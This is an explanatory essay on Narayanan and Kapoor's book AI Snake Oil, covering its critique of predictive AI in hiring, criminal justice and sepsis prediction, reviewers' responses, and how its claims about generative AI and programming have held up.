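# The book AI Snake Oil by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: its claims and their reception

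## The book, its division of AI into kinds, and its reception

*AI Snake Oil* (2024) is a book for general readers by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there when it came out. Its subtitle is *What Artificial Intelligence Can Do, What It Can't, and How to Tell the Difference*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people use the term "artificial intelligence" (AI) for technologies that have little in common. Some of these have improved a great deal, but others do not work, and they think most of the bogus products are systems sold as able to predict what will happen to a person.

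Princeton University Press published the hardback in September 2024 and a paperback, with a new preface and epilogue, in September 2025. After an introduction, the chapters cover predictive AI (2 and 3), generative AI (4), whether advanced AI could end humanity (5) and social media (6). Chapter 7 is about why myths about AI persist, and chapter 8 is about why institutions buy snake oil, what regulation can do and how work may change.

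The book grew out of *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a 2019 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Narayanan said that much of what companies were selling as AI could not work. His first example was software that claims to judge a job applicant's personality from body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what the applicant says. He called it an elaborate random number generator. He sorted AI into three rough groups. Perception tasks, such as recognising a face or a song, were improving fast because they have a right answer for the machine to learn. Automated judgment, such as catching spam or hate speech, would always involve some error because reasonable people disagree about the right answer. He called predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, "fundamentally dubious". The talk went viral on Twitter, and people downloaded the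 slides tens of thousands of times, according to Raconteur's *Generative AI regulation is important for its progress*.

Kapoor came from Facebook, where he had helped create AI for content moderation, as Elizabeth Quill notes in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. He asked every potential doctoral adviser what they would do if a tech company sued them. Narayanan said he would be glad, because a threat would mean his research was having an impact, Edward Ongweso Jr. relates in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*. In the autumn of 2020 Kapoor took Limits to Prediction, a graduate seminar that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* traces Kapoor and Narayanan's joint research on failed predictions to that course.

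### One word for many technologies

The book opens in an alternate universe where people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes, buses and spacecraft. Two sides argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, and nobody notices that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rocket scientists make a breakthrough, people call their car dealer to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters profit from the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor then ask the reader to replace "vehicle" with "artificial intelligence". ChatGPT and the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants are both called AI, but they differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

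Narayanan and Kapoor define AI snake oil as AI "that does not and cannot work as advertised". Their standard example is the video interview scorer. The phrase comes from patent medicine. Hendrix (2024), in an interview with the authors also titled *AI Snake Oil*, recounts that federal investigators examined Clark Stanley's Snake Oil in 1917 and found mineral oil, what looked like beef fat, red pepper and turpentine. The definition has two conditions, and "cannot" is much harder to establish than "does not", since a product that fails today but works after next year's update is immature, not snake oil. The authors hedge the word in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology after their next project, where they write "do not (and perhaps cannot)".

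Generative AI produces content, such as a chatbot's answer or an image of a cow wearing a pink sweater in a kitchen. Narayanan and Kapoor think its progress is real but its products are still unreliable. Content moderation means deciding which posts a social media platform removes, limits or leaves up, and enforcing those decisions. Programs do some of the enforcing, for example by scanning uploaded photos for nudity.

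Predictive AI forecasts an outcome for a person to guide a decision about them. In 2013 the insurer Allstate wanted to set rates in Maryland with a model designed to bring in more money without losing too many customers. The model produced what Narayanan and Kapoor call a "suckers list" of people facing sharp rate increases. Customers over 62 were heavily overrepresented on the list, possibly because older people shop around less. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory.

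Allstate is an odd example of AI that does not work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the new prices would have raised revenue, so the predictions were probably good enough for the company. The problem was how Allstate wanted to use them. They also recognize that AI can harm people because it works, and their clearest example is face recognition used for mass surveillance. In the 2019 talk, Narayanan listed it among the technologies making real progress but marked it with an asterisk, because its accuracy was the reason to worry. Demanding proof that a product works is a sensible response to a company selling video interview scores, but it does not protect people from a government that can identify any face in a crowd. More accurate face recognition would make that surveillance more harmful.

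The book defines its kinds of AI by different criteria. Content moderation is a task, generative AI is a technology, and predictive AI is something in between. In the Princeton Engineering interview *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan describes predictive AI by its use: governments and companies make life-altering decisions with it by predicting people's behaviour. Kapoor says in the same interview that it rests on "decades-old tools". A language model that ranks job applicants fits Narayanan's description, because the employer uses it to predict who will do well in the job, but not Kapoor's, because it is the same sort of system that runs ChatGPT.

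Most of the book's objections concern what a tool is used for, so they apply to old and new tools alike. In hiring, for example, two applicants may send near-identical résumés when one is about to move abroad and the other would stay for ten years, and no model can tell that from the résumés, however well it writes. Applicants can stuff a résumé with keywords whatever kind of software processes it. If many employers buy from one vendor, a quirk in the model can lead all of them to reject the same person.

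Any argument that predictive AI has stood still does depend on it. A language model can take in a cover letter that an older scoring formula had to ignore, so whether it predicts job performance any better has to be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that chatbots produce convincing text without regard for the truth also applies here. When a recruiter asks the model to justify a ranking, it may give a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how it ranked the applicants. If the employer only wants to know which applicants hold a nursing licence, the model isn't forecasting anything, and most of the case against predictive AI doesn't apply.

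### Why the hype persists

In 2019 Narayanan hypothesised that bad AI sells because a few technologies make real, well-publicised progress and companies then call whatever product they have AI. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, was a remarkable achievement, but it had nothing in common with a tool for predicting job performance.

In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor spread the blame more widely. Companies have few incentives to be open. *Review of AI Snake Oil* (Boulter, 2026) quotes a passage saying that when outsiders don't understand an AI product, the usual reason is that its maker has closed it to scrutiny. Developers sell automation as a way to save on staff, then add fine print saying that a human should always supervise it. Researchers and funders excite each other about the latest approach. Investment pours in, the applications disappoint, and the money dries up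 in what the field calls an AI winter. Newsrooms under commercial pressure repeat the industry's claims because they bring clicks, and Kapoor complains of articles that illustrate "glorified Excel spreadsheets" with pictures of the Terminator.

Narayanan and Kapoor also consider why institutions buy AI that doesn't work. "Broken AI is appealing to broken institutions," Narayanan told Hendrix. A personnel department with a thousand applications for one post gets a list of ten names and an excuse for choosing them, even if the software picked them almost at random.

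This account is best documented where it concerns researchers, because Narayanan and Kapoor checked the research themselves. To find out how well a model predicts, a researcher trains it on one part of the data and tests it on a part held back. Data leakage gives the model information it should not have, often about the test data, which makes its score too high. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this to giving away the answers before an exam. In one study of high blood pressure, the data given to the model included whether patients were taking drugs for the condition.

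Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula that turns facts such as national income into a probability. Newer papers reported that complex machine-learning models did far better. From 124 papers, Kapoor and Narayanan kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested on held-back data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage. These were the only ones that claimed the complex models performed better, and all had appeared in top journals.

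Data on countries are full of gaps, and researchers commonly fill these with estimates based on the numbers they do have. In one of the papers, the team filled the gaps in the training and test data together, so the estimates in the training data could draw on cases that were supposed to stay hidden. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset with its gaps already filled, and the fourth gave its model stand-ins for the outcome it was meant to predict.

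Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three papers, the complex models now did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case of civil war above a random case without one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another of the 12 papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so its reported AUC of 0.85 could plausibly have been anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

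The 2023 paper listed 294 affected studies in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University had reached 648 in 30 fields, including 156 of the 171 papers examined in one review of legal research. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had already found errors, so these totals can't be used as an error rate. They also left commercial products out of the study, and finding that a new method performs no better than an old one doesn't show how well either predicts. Still, the civil war case illustrates how hype can arise without fraud, because the mistakes that inflated the results also made the papers exciting. Narayanan says he has made several such errors in his own work and expects to make more.

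### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book. *Nature* put it among its ten best books of 2024, and Bloomberg included it in a list of 49. Quill wrote in *Science News* that the authors "squarely achieve" their aim of helping people tell AI that works from snake oil, and Kirkus Reviews found "highly useful advice" in it for nearly everyone. The economist Jason Furman, however, gave it a mixed review on Goodreads, complaining that it fails to compare AI with the flawed humans it would replace. Joshua Rothman wondered in *The New Yorker* whether the authors were too sceptical about current systems.

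Ongweso's review in The New Republic was the harshest. He praises the book's debunking but objects to much of what Narayanan and Kapoor build on it. He argues that understanding AI requires asking who controls it and to what ends. Their history of neural networks focuses on excitable researchers and disappointed funders and leaves out the military almost entirely, even though the US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and the CIA used it in the early 1960s to identify military targets. Ongweso also objects to their hope of cutting demand for snake oil by repairing the institutions that buy it. He argues that police forces, border agencies and armies may be working as intended, and that a system that lends authority to what they already wanted to do is useful to them whether or not it predicts anything. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* makes a similar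 complaint about the debunking of AI in general, while granting that there is plenty of hype.

Ongweso is largely right about remedies, and the Allstate case supports him. A refusal on grounds of discrimination stopped the company in Maryland. Nobody had fooled Allstate, so a better-informed insurance executive would have changed nothing. Ongweso is less fair in treating hype as Narayanan and Kapoor's whole diagnosis, since they also write about surveillance, call for regulation and condemn the exploitation of the workers who label data for AI. He also mocks them for remarking that people who object to AI in hiring can simply not apply for such jobs. The remark is silly, but two sentences later they concede that the problem returns if many companies use the same AI.

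Simon Boulter also reads the book with political economy in mind, but he reaches nearly the opposite verdict. Boulter thinks Narayanan and Kapoor deal successfully with the political and commercial questions. He complains that they never investigate whether AI discourages people, particularly the young, from the slow, critical thinking they need to handle the problems it creates. Narayanan and Kapoor end chapter 8 with two sketches of growing up with AI, but these don't amount to an investigation. The gap matters most for their view that generative AI can help most knowledge workers, and much less for their case against predictive AI. Boulter offers no evidence that AI discourages this kind of thinking.

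Alexya Martinez, in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly* (2025), found the book too Western, writing that Narayanan and Kapoor "do not fully explore how AI impacts other countries". They do describe data-labelling firms that recruit in refugee camps and collapsing economies, and chapter 6 has a section called "Cultural Incompetence". But many of their cases, including Allstate, are American, and a prominent foreign one is Dutch. The Netherlands falsely accused 30,000 parents, mostly from immigrant families, of benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Since Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure of predictive AI to human behaviour in general, cases from more of the world would have tested the claim better.

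## The case against predictive AI in hiring, criminal justice and healthcare

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior", as quoted by Science News. They don't always go that far. In the opening chapter they write that predictive AI "often does not work at all", and in a joint interview with Princeton Engineering, Narayanan says the difficulty of prediction "doesn't mean we should never use it".

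A court should drop predictive AI if it cannot work, no matter how badly judges decide without it. But if predictive AI can work but often fails, the court has to find out how well a particular tool predicts and what it would replace.

### Five faults

Chapter 2 describes five ways predictive AI goes wrong. The chapter summary in AI as Normal Technology calls predictive AI's shortcomings "hard to fix".

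An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. Vij's review retells the book's example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, which implied that the hospital could send them home early. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which Narayanan co-wrote, explains that hospitals tended to put patients with asthma in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that sent them home because of the score would have deprived them of that treatment.

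Secret scoring methods encourage people to game them. Michael Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, mentions the book's example of automated video interviews, where applicants use words like "conglomerate" or arrange books and paintings behind them. The books may well raise their scores. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites journalists who digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video. The video analysis tool Retorio then gave the same performance a much higher score. Adding glasses also raised it.

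Overautomation leaves people with no workable way to challenge a mistake. In one case from the opening chapter, software predicted that an 85-year-old American would be ready to leave care in 17 days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped. In the Dutch benefits scandal, many accusations rested on incorrect data that parents could not correct. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fault is inherent, because explanations and appeals need staff, and institutions buy the software to save on staff.

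A model may also be trained on people who differ from those it is used to judge. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whom to hold before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. A score that indicates serious danger in the training data therefore indicates far less danger in those places, and the courts there lock up too many people.

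Finally, predictive AI can worsen inequality. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that picked out patients for extra care. As Wang and colleagues explain, the software was supposed to identify healthcare needs but predicted healthcare costs. Black patients cost less on average because they had more trouble getting treatment, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Inzlicht draws a different lesson. The researchers found the cause, changed what the software predicted and, by his account, effectively eliminated the bias. "Good luck doing that with human decision-making," he adds. His account is evidence against the view that the faults are hard to fix.

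All five faults can occur even when human behaviour is predictable. The pneumonia model was probably right about which patients would survive with the care they were getting, and the other healthcare software may have predicted costs very well. These cases are good reasons to test the whole decision, including what happens to people afterwards, but the claim that prediction itself must fail needs evidence about accuracy.

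### How accurate the predictions are

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, led by Matthew Salganik. In it, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades and the household's material hardship. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores 0. Jason Collins (2026) reports in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil* that the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Although the teams had thousands of data points on each child, their machine-learning models did about as well as simple formulas using a few facts.

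COMPAS looks similar. American courts use this commercial tool to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Given one defendant who was later rearrested and one who was not, COMPAS gives the first a higher score 64% of the time (an AUC of 0.64). It draws on 137 questions, but a rule using only age and prior offences does about as well, and so do people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

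Narayanan and Kapoor compare both results to flipping a coin. That understates the results, and Collins calls the comparison "kind of ridiculous" in the case of COMPAS. The comparison with the two-fact rule is a stronger criticism. If age and prior offences predict rearrest as well as 137 questions do, the vendor's product adds little, though rearrest is still somewhat predictable.

There is hardly any independent evidence that predictive AI works in hiring. HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, has reported AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81, better than COMPAS. But it trains its models on people the employer has already hired, and the "performance" it predicts may be whether a flight attendant stays for a year or how clients rate a tutor. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, no vendor has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. Vendors do advertise bias audits,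 but a random number generator would pass one, because these audits don't test whether the scores are accurate.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, whose medical records software covers more than half of American patients, sold hospitals a model that regularly updated its estimate of each patient's risk. The company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

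To judge how far to trust an alert, a nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, which AUC doesn't measure. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of the others (its specificity).

In 1,000 hospitalisations, then, 70 patients get sepsis. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags 17% of the other 930 patients, or 158 people. Of the 181 alerts, 23 are right, so the positive predictive value is about 13%, less than double the 7% chance that any patient has sepsis. In *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say 88% of alerts are false alarms, which agrees apart from rounding.

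Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, a form of data leakage that meant it could "predict" sepsis in someone whom a doctor was already treating for it.

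In 2024, Michigan researchers tested the sepsis model on the records of 77,000 adults. When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That figure fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they included only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers concluded, in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, that the model was probably relying on clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

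Epic had responded to the earlier criticism by saying that its tools got their purpose from the clinical routines around them. A year later it stopped selling the one-size-fits-all model. Version 2, which hospitals can tune to their own patients, came out in November 2022, nearly two years before *AI Snake Oil*. The first large test of it at several health systems came in 2026, too late to be included in either edition of the book.

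That test, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. Version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so its accuracy doesn't come only from picking up on clinicians' suspicions.

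Its alerts are still mostly wrong, largely because sepsis is rare. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, only 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, so even a low rate of false alarms among the other 98% produces far more false alarms than true ones. Still, patients the model flagged there were about 11 times as likely as the average patient to develop sepsis.

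Results at other hospitals are mixed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. Its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned version at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Its AUC was 0.86 when judged once per hospital stay. When each prediction was judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference between the two studies, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over the same eight hours. None of the three teams measured whether the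 model saves lives.

Version 2 is clearly better, but according to Epic's own figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 using version 2. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about untested software still applies to the organisations using version 1.

It is much less clear that sepsis belongs in an argument about human behaviour, because an infection does not make decisions. Wang and colleagues themselves contrast social outcomes with "relatively deterministic physical or biological systems", then use Epic's model as their example of the limits to predicting social outcomes. The human behaviour that mattered most was that of the doctors, whose prescriptions made the model look better than it was. Epic's first model failed because of poor definitions, leaked information and a lack of local testing, all of which engineers could address.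 The episode is strong evidence against trusting a vendor's numbers but poor evidence that predictive AI will never work, and the improvement in version 2 counts against that claim.

### Compared with what?

Inzlicht mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare predictive AI with perfection when they should compare it with people. Jason Furman made much the same complaint in his Goodreads review. Inzlicht argues that interviewers and parole boards are inconsistent and biased, and that people can game them too. A friend of his with perfect eyesight wore fake glasses to a job interview to look smarter. Somebody still has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive care bed, and Inzlicht thinks algorithms usually lead to better decisions.

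Collins adds that a weak model can be useful. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose a school can help only a tenth of its students and wants to reach the tenth who need it most. Choosing at random would reach 10% of the neediest students. Under standard statistical assumptions, choosing with a model that has an R² of 0.2 would reach close to 30%. With an R² of 0.05, the figure is about 18%, though this estimate is rougher because most of the Challenge outcomes predicted at that level were yes-or-no events.

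This is a good answer to the remark about coin flips, but random choice is easy to beat. Teachers know their students and would also beat it, and a simple formula would capture most of the gain. The value of finding 30% also depends on how the list is used. Since the list is as long as the group it is meant to find, about 70% of the students on it are not among the neediest tenth. That error rate does little harm if the list is used to assign extra tutoring, but it would be appalling if the list were used to decide whom to jail.

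In his essay, Narayanan himself cites some of the best evidence for Inzlicht's side, a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Narayanan finds nothing wrong with the argument but says it leaves open how dangerous a person must be before jail is justified. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing tool can identify defendants who are risky enough to detain, which would apply even to a tool that predicts better than judges.

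Gains in a simulation may not carry over to real courts. When Kentucky introduced risk scores, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, so white defendants benefited more, even though the scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion.

Narayanan and Kapoor report ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high risk more often than white ones. Collins also criticises them for not mentioning that some such gap is unavoidable when rearrest rates differ between the two groups and the score is equally precise for both.

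A made-up example shows why. Police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 60% of those rearrested in each group high risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct in each. In the first group, it labels 50 people high risk, including 20 of the 50 who are never rearrested (40%). In the second, it labels 20 people high risk, including 8 of the 80 who are never rearrested (10%). The tool treats the groups alike by the first two measures, but people who are never rearrested are four times as likely to be labelled high risk if they are in the first group. Equalising that risk would mean giving up one of the other two equalities, unless the tool never wrongly labelled anyone high risk.

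Wang and colleagues accept this mathematics but reply that the choice between definitions of fairness is political and that developers rarely explain the one they made. They also point out that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, since the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Collins thinks a simple, public formula would at least let people argue about the trade-off and then enforce what they decide. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Wang and colleagues also recommend simpler models and rules that the public can understand, such as the age bands for early Covid vaccines. Inzlicht's example of a good algorithm, a weighted score for graduate admissions, can be calculated by hand.

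### Lotteries and broken institutions

When places are scarce, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which chooses at random among candidates who pass a basic threshold. Inzlicht ridicules the idea by imagining a parole board that draws names from a hat. Wang and colleagues say that lotteries may not suit decisions such as setting bail, so his example doesn't describe what they propose. He makes a more interesting objection in a footnote, where he points out that anyone who uses a threshold admits that some prediction is possible.

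Being able to screen out unqualified applicants doesn't rule out a lottery among the rest. An employer may know that an applicant without a nursing licence can't do the job but have no idea which of 200 licensed nurses would do it best. A lottery among the 200 is cheap and hard to game, but it makes sense only if the available scores carry almost no information. If they are as good as the best ones in the Fragile Families Challenge, drawing lots gives up a real advantage, and the employer needs a better reason for doing it.

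Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Inzlicht with their account of broken institutions, though they begin by agreeing with him. In the book, they hypothesize that employers don't care whether hiring software works. Ordinary interviews are also poor at finding good workers, so a company loses little by switching and gains some legal protection. Narayanan adds that the burden falls on applicants, mostly people seeking work in shops and call centres, who have to perform for a robot. The psychologists and engineers who build such tools are rarely screened by them.

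Since then Narayanan and Kapoor have moved towards repairing predictive tools, which suggests they think machine learning can sometimes help with decisions about people. Both co-wrote Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a working paper on software that makes such decisions. Narayanan recommends its approach of estimating whom a particular action would help rather than who is at risk. A student who is failing and a student who is leaving to start a company may be equally likely to drop out, but only the failing student needs a tutor.

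"Will likely never work" is therefore too strong, and the unpredictability of human behaviour doesn't explain enough of the failures to support it. *Against Predictive Optimization* makes a better version of the argument. Wang and colleagues examined eight widely used or consequential systems and found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in every one. They chose the systems for their importance, and some of the evidence is circumstantial, so this can't show that every such system fails. But they conclude only that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it on people, and the histories of Epic's first model and of hiring software support that conclusion. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm. To apply that test, a court or hospital has to compare the system with human judgment, as Inzlicht asks.

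## Generative AI and content moderation: the book's claims and how they aged

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less critical of generative AI and automated content moderation than of predictive AI. They accept that both often work, and they attribute most of the problems to how people use them. Furman complained on Goodreads that the social media chapter "feels out of place". It does feel out of place after two chapters on failed predictions, but it has a lot in common with the chapter on chatbots, because both describe tools that can work and still cause problems. A news site can publish a fluent article that nobody has checked, and a program can correctly detect nudity in a photograph that the platform should have left up.

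The two chapters are older than the publication date suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor submitted the final manuscript in January 2024. They give that date in *FAQ about the book and our writing*, a post in their newsletter, which was then also called AI Snake Oil. They also say there that they asked whether each paragraph would be relevant in five years, almost three of which have now passed.

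### Useful but careless of the truth

Chapter 4 is favourable to generative AI from its first page, where Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves enthusiastic users and write that it "can be useful for most knowledge workers", as Boulter quotes them. A week after publication they widened the claim to "essentially every knowledge worker". One of their examples is Be My Eyes, an app that describes what is in front of a blind person's phone. Paul Ohm, reviewing the book for Jotwell in June 2026, found it "surprisingly bullish" about generative AI and blamed the publisher's marketing department for a title that describes only half the book.

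Narayanan and Kapoor's main warning is that chatbots produce "bullshit", meaning speech intended to persuade without regard for the truth. Narayanan told Angwin (2023), in *Decoding the Hype About AI*, that developers train chatbots to produce plausible text rather than true text, though much of it is true. The book cites CNET, a news website that used AI to write articles in 2022 and was embarrassed when many of them turned out to contain errors.

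Reviewers disagree about whether the book treats false output as a permanent defect. According to Publishers Weekly, Narayanan and Kapoor contend that chatbots can't be stopped from giving false information, and suggest that this undercuts any hoped-for gains in efficiency. Collins's impression was that they see the risks of generative AI as engineering or policy problems and think false output is becoming less common.

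Vij's *Navigating the AI Hype* cites page 138 for the claim that a model trained only on true statements would still produce falsehoods. For example, a model trained on thousands of correct birthdays learns that a date follows the words "was born on". When asked about a person who isn't in the data, it can produce a date that looks like the others but is wrong.

So the book does rule out cleaning up the training data as a cure for false output. That is compatible with Collins's reading, because an error that never disappears can still become rare. Publishers Weekly's point about efficiency is hard to reconcile with the favourable remarks at the start of the chapter. A draft with three mistakes still saves time if finding them takes ten minutes and writing it would have taken two hours. It remains unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor think some other design could eliminate false output.

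Later measurements favour the view that engineering can reduce hallucination. In *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered nearly everything and got 75% of the questions wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half and got 26% wrong. It made fewer errors because it declined more often, and its share of correct answers was slightly lower (22% against 24%). The questions are deliberately hard, so neither error rate is a guide to everyday use.

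People still publish AI-generated text without checking it. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Shaky Future of Truth* describes a book whose author, Rosenbaum, disclosed in the acknowledgements that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. The book quoted the journalist Kara Swisher on the moral emptiness of AI. Swisher denied saying it, and Rosenbaum apologised. The quotation sounded right, but nobody had checked it with her. CNET made the same mistake, though one invented quotation can't show how common the problem is.

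Joyner reports that a bonus chapter in the audiobook discusses using AI to review scientific literature, where it tends to favour papers that are already well known. Even if every citation in such a review were real and correctly summarised, little-known work would still become harder to find.

### Programming and mathematics

In the preface to the 2025 paperback, Narayanan and Kapoor are even more positive about AI for programming. They write that it can produce "entire applications, albeit simple ones" from a description, and that they find it hard to imagine going back to writing code without it. They also warn that AI-generated code can contain subtle bugs and that, for now, users must be careful.

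Programmers' enthusiasm is weak evidence by itself, because they can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Narayanan and Kapoor may well have been right about their own work.

That experiment tested the tools of early 2025, and both it and the preface aged quickly. In November, two months after the paperback, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which *November Inflection* (2026) treats as a turning point, especially when combined with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The author, who had been writing code for almost four decades, stopped doing it by hand at about that time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount that by May 2026 Google was claiming that a team of agents had built an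 entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "albeit simple ones" was fair when they wrote it but out of date within a few months.

The warning about bugs has held up better. In February 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a paper in AI as Normal Technology on measuring the gap between agents' capability and their reliability. An agent that completes a job correctly eight times out of ten can do the job, but if the customer can't tell which two attempts failed, someone has to check all ten.

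Mathematics is a harder case for the book. Vij summarises chapter 4 as saying that generative models are pattern matchers and not reasoning beings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on this basis that Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed a *New York Times* journalist by seeming sentient because it was reproducing the kind of thing that AI characters say in fiction. That is a sensible explanation of the Bing episode, but it was a wrong guide to what such models would be able to do. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Even if we still call the model a pattern matcher, we can no longer infer from that what it can't do.

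Joshua Rothman had worried about this in *The New Yorker* in August 2024, a month before the book came out. He wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor were deeply sceptical about current AI and what it could achieve, and added, "Perhaps they shouldn't be." Drawing on an interview with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, he argued that the potential was already there and that a great deal of money was going into developing it. Furman also thought them too sceptical about progress, though he said he had no strong convictions about who was right. Rothman has turned out to be right about what the technology could achieve. He was less fair to their view of generative AI in particular, since they accepted that its progress was real and expected it to benefit people in the long run.

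Models can settle a famous conjecture and also make up a quotation. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses its title phrase for this unevenness. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, but that is often not true of these models.

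This is partly because some work is easy to check. The main result on the Poincaré conjecture is proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and programmers can run their code against tests. A model that generates text without regard for its truth can still be very useful if something else catches its mistakes. But no program can check whether Kara Swisher made a particular remark in conversation. This suggests a narrower version of the book's warning that has held up well, which is that fluent text is most dangerous where checking is slow or nobody does it.

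### Deepfakes and unpaid work

Narayanan and Kapoor have been consistently calm about political deepfakes. In December 2024 they looked at 78 of them from that year's elections and wrote in the headline of their piece for AI Snake Oil that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". They had told Hendrix much the same that September. Narayanan thought the real problem was declining trust in the press, and Kapoor said hidden watermarks in AI output would not help because attackers can easily get around them.

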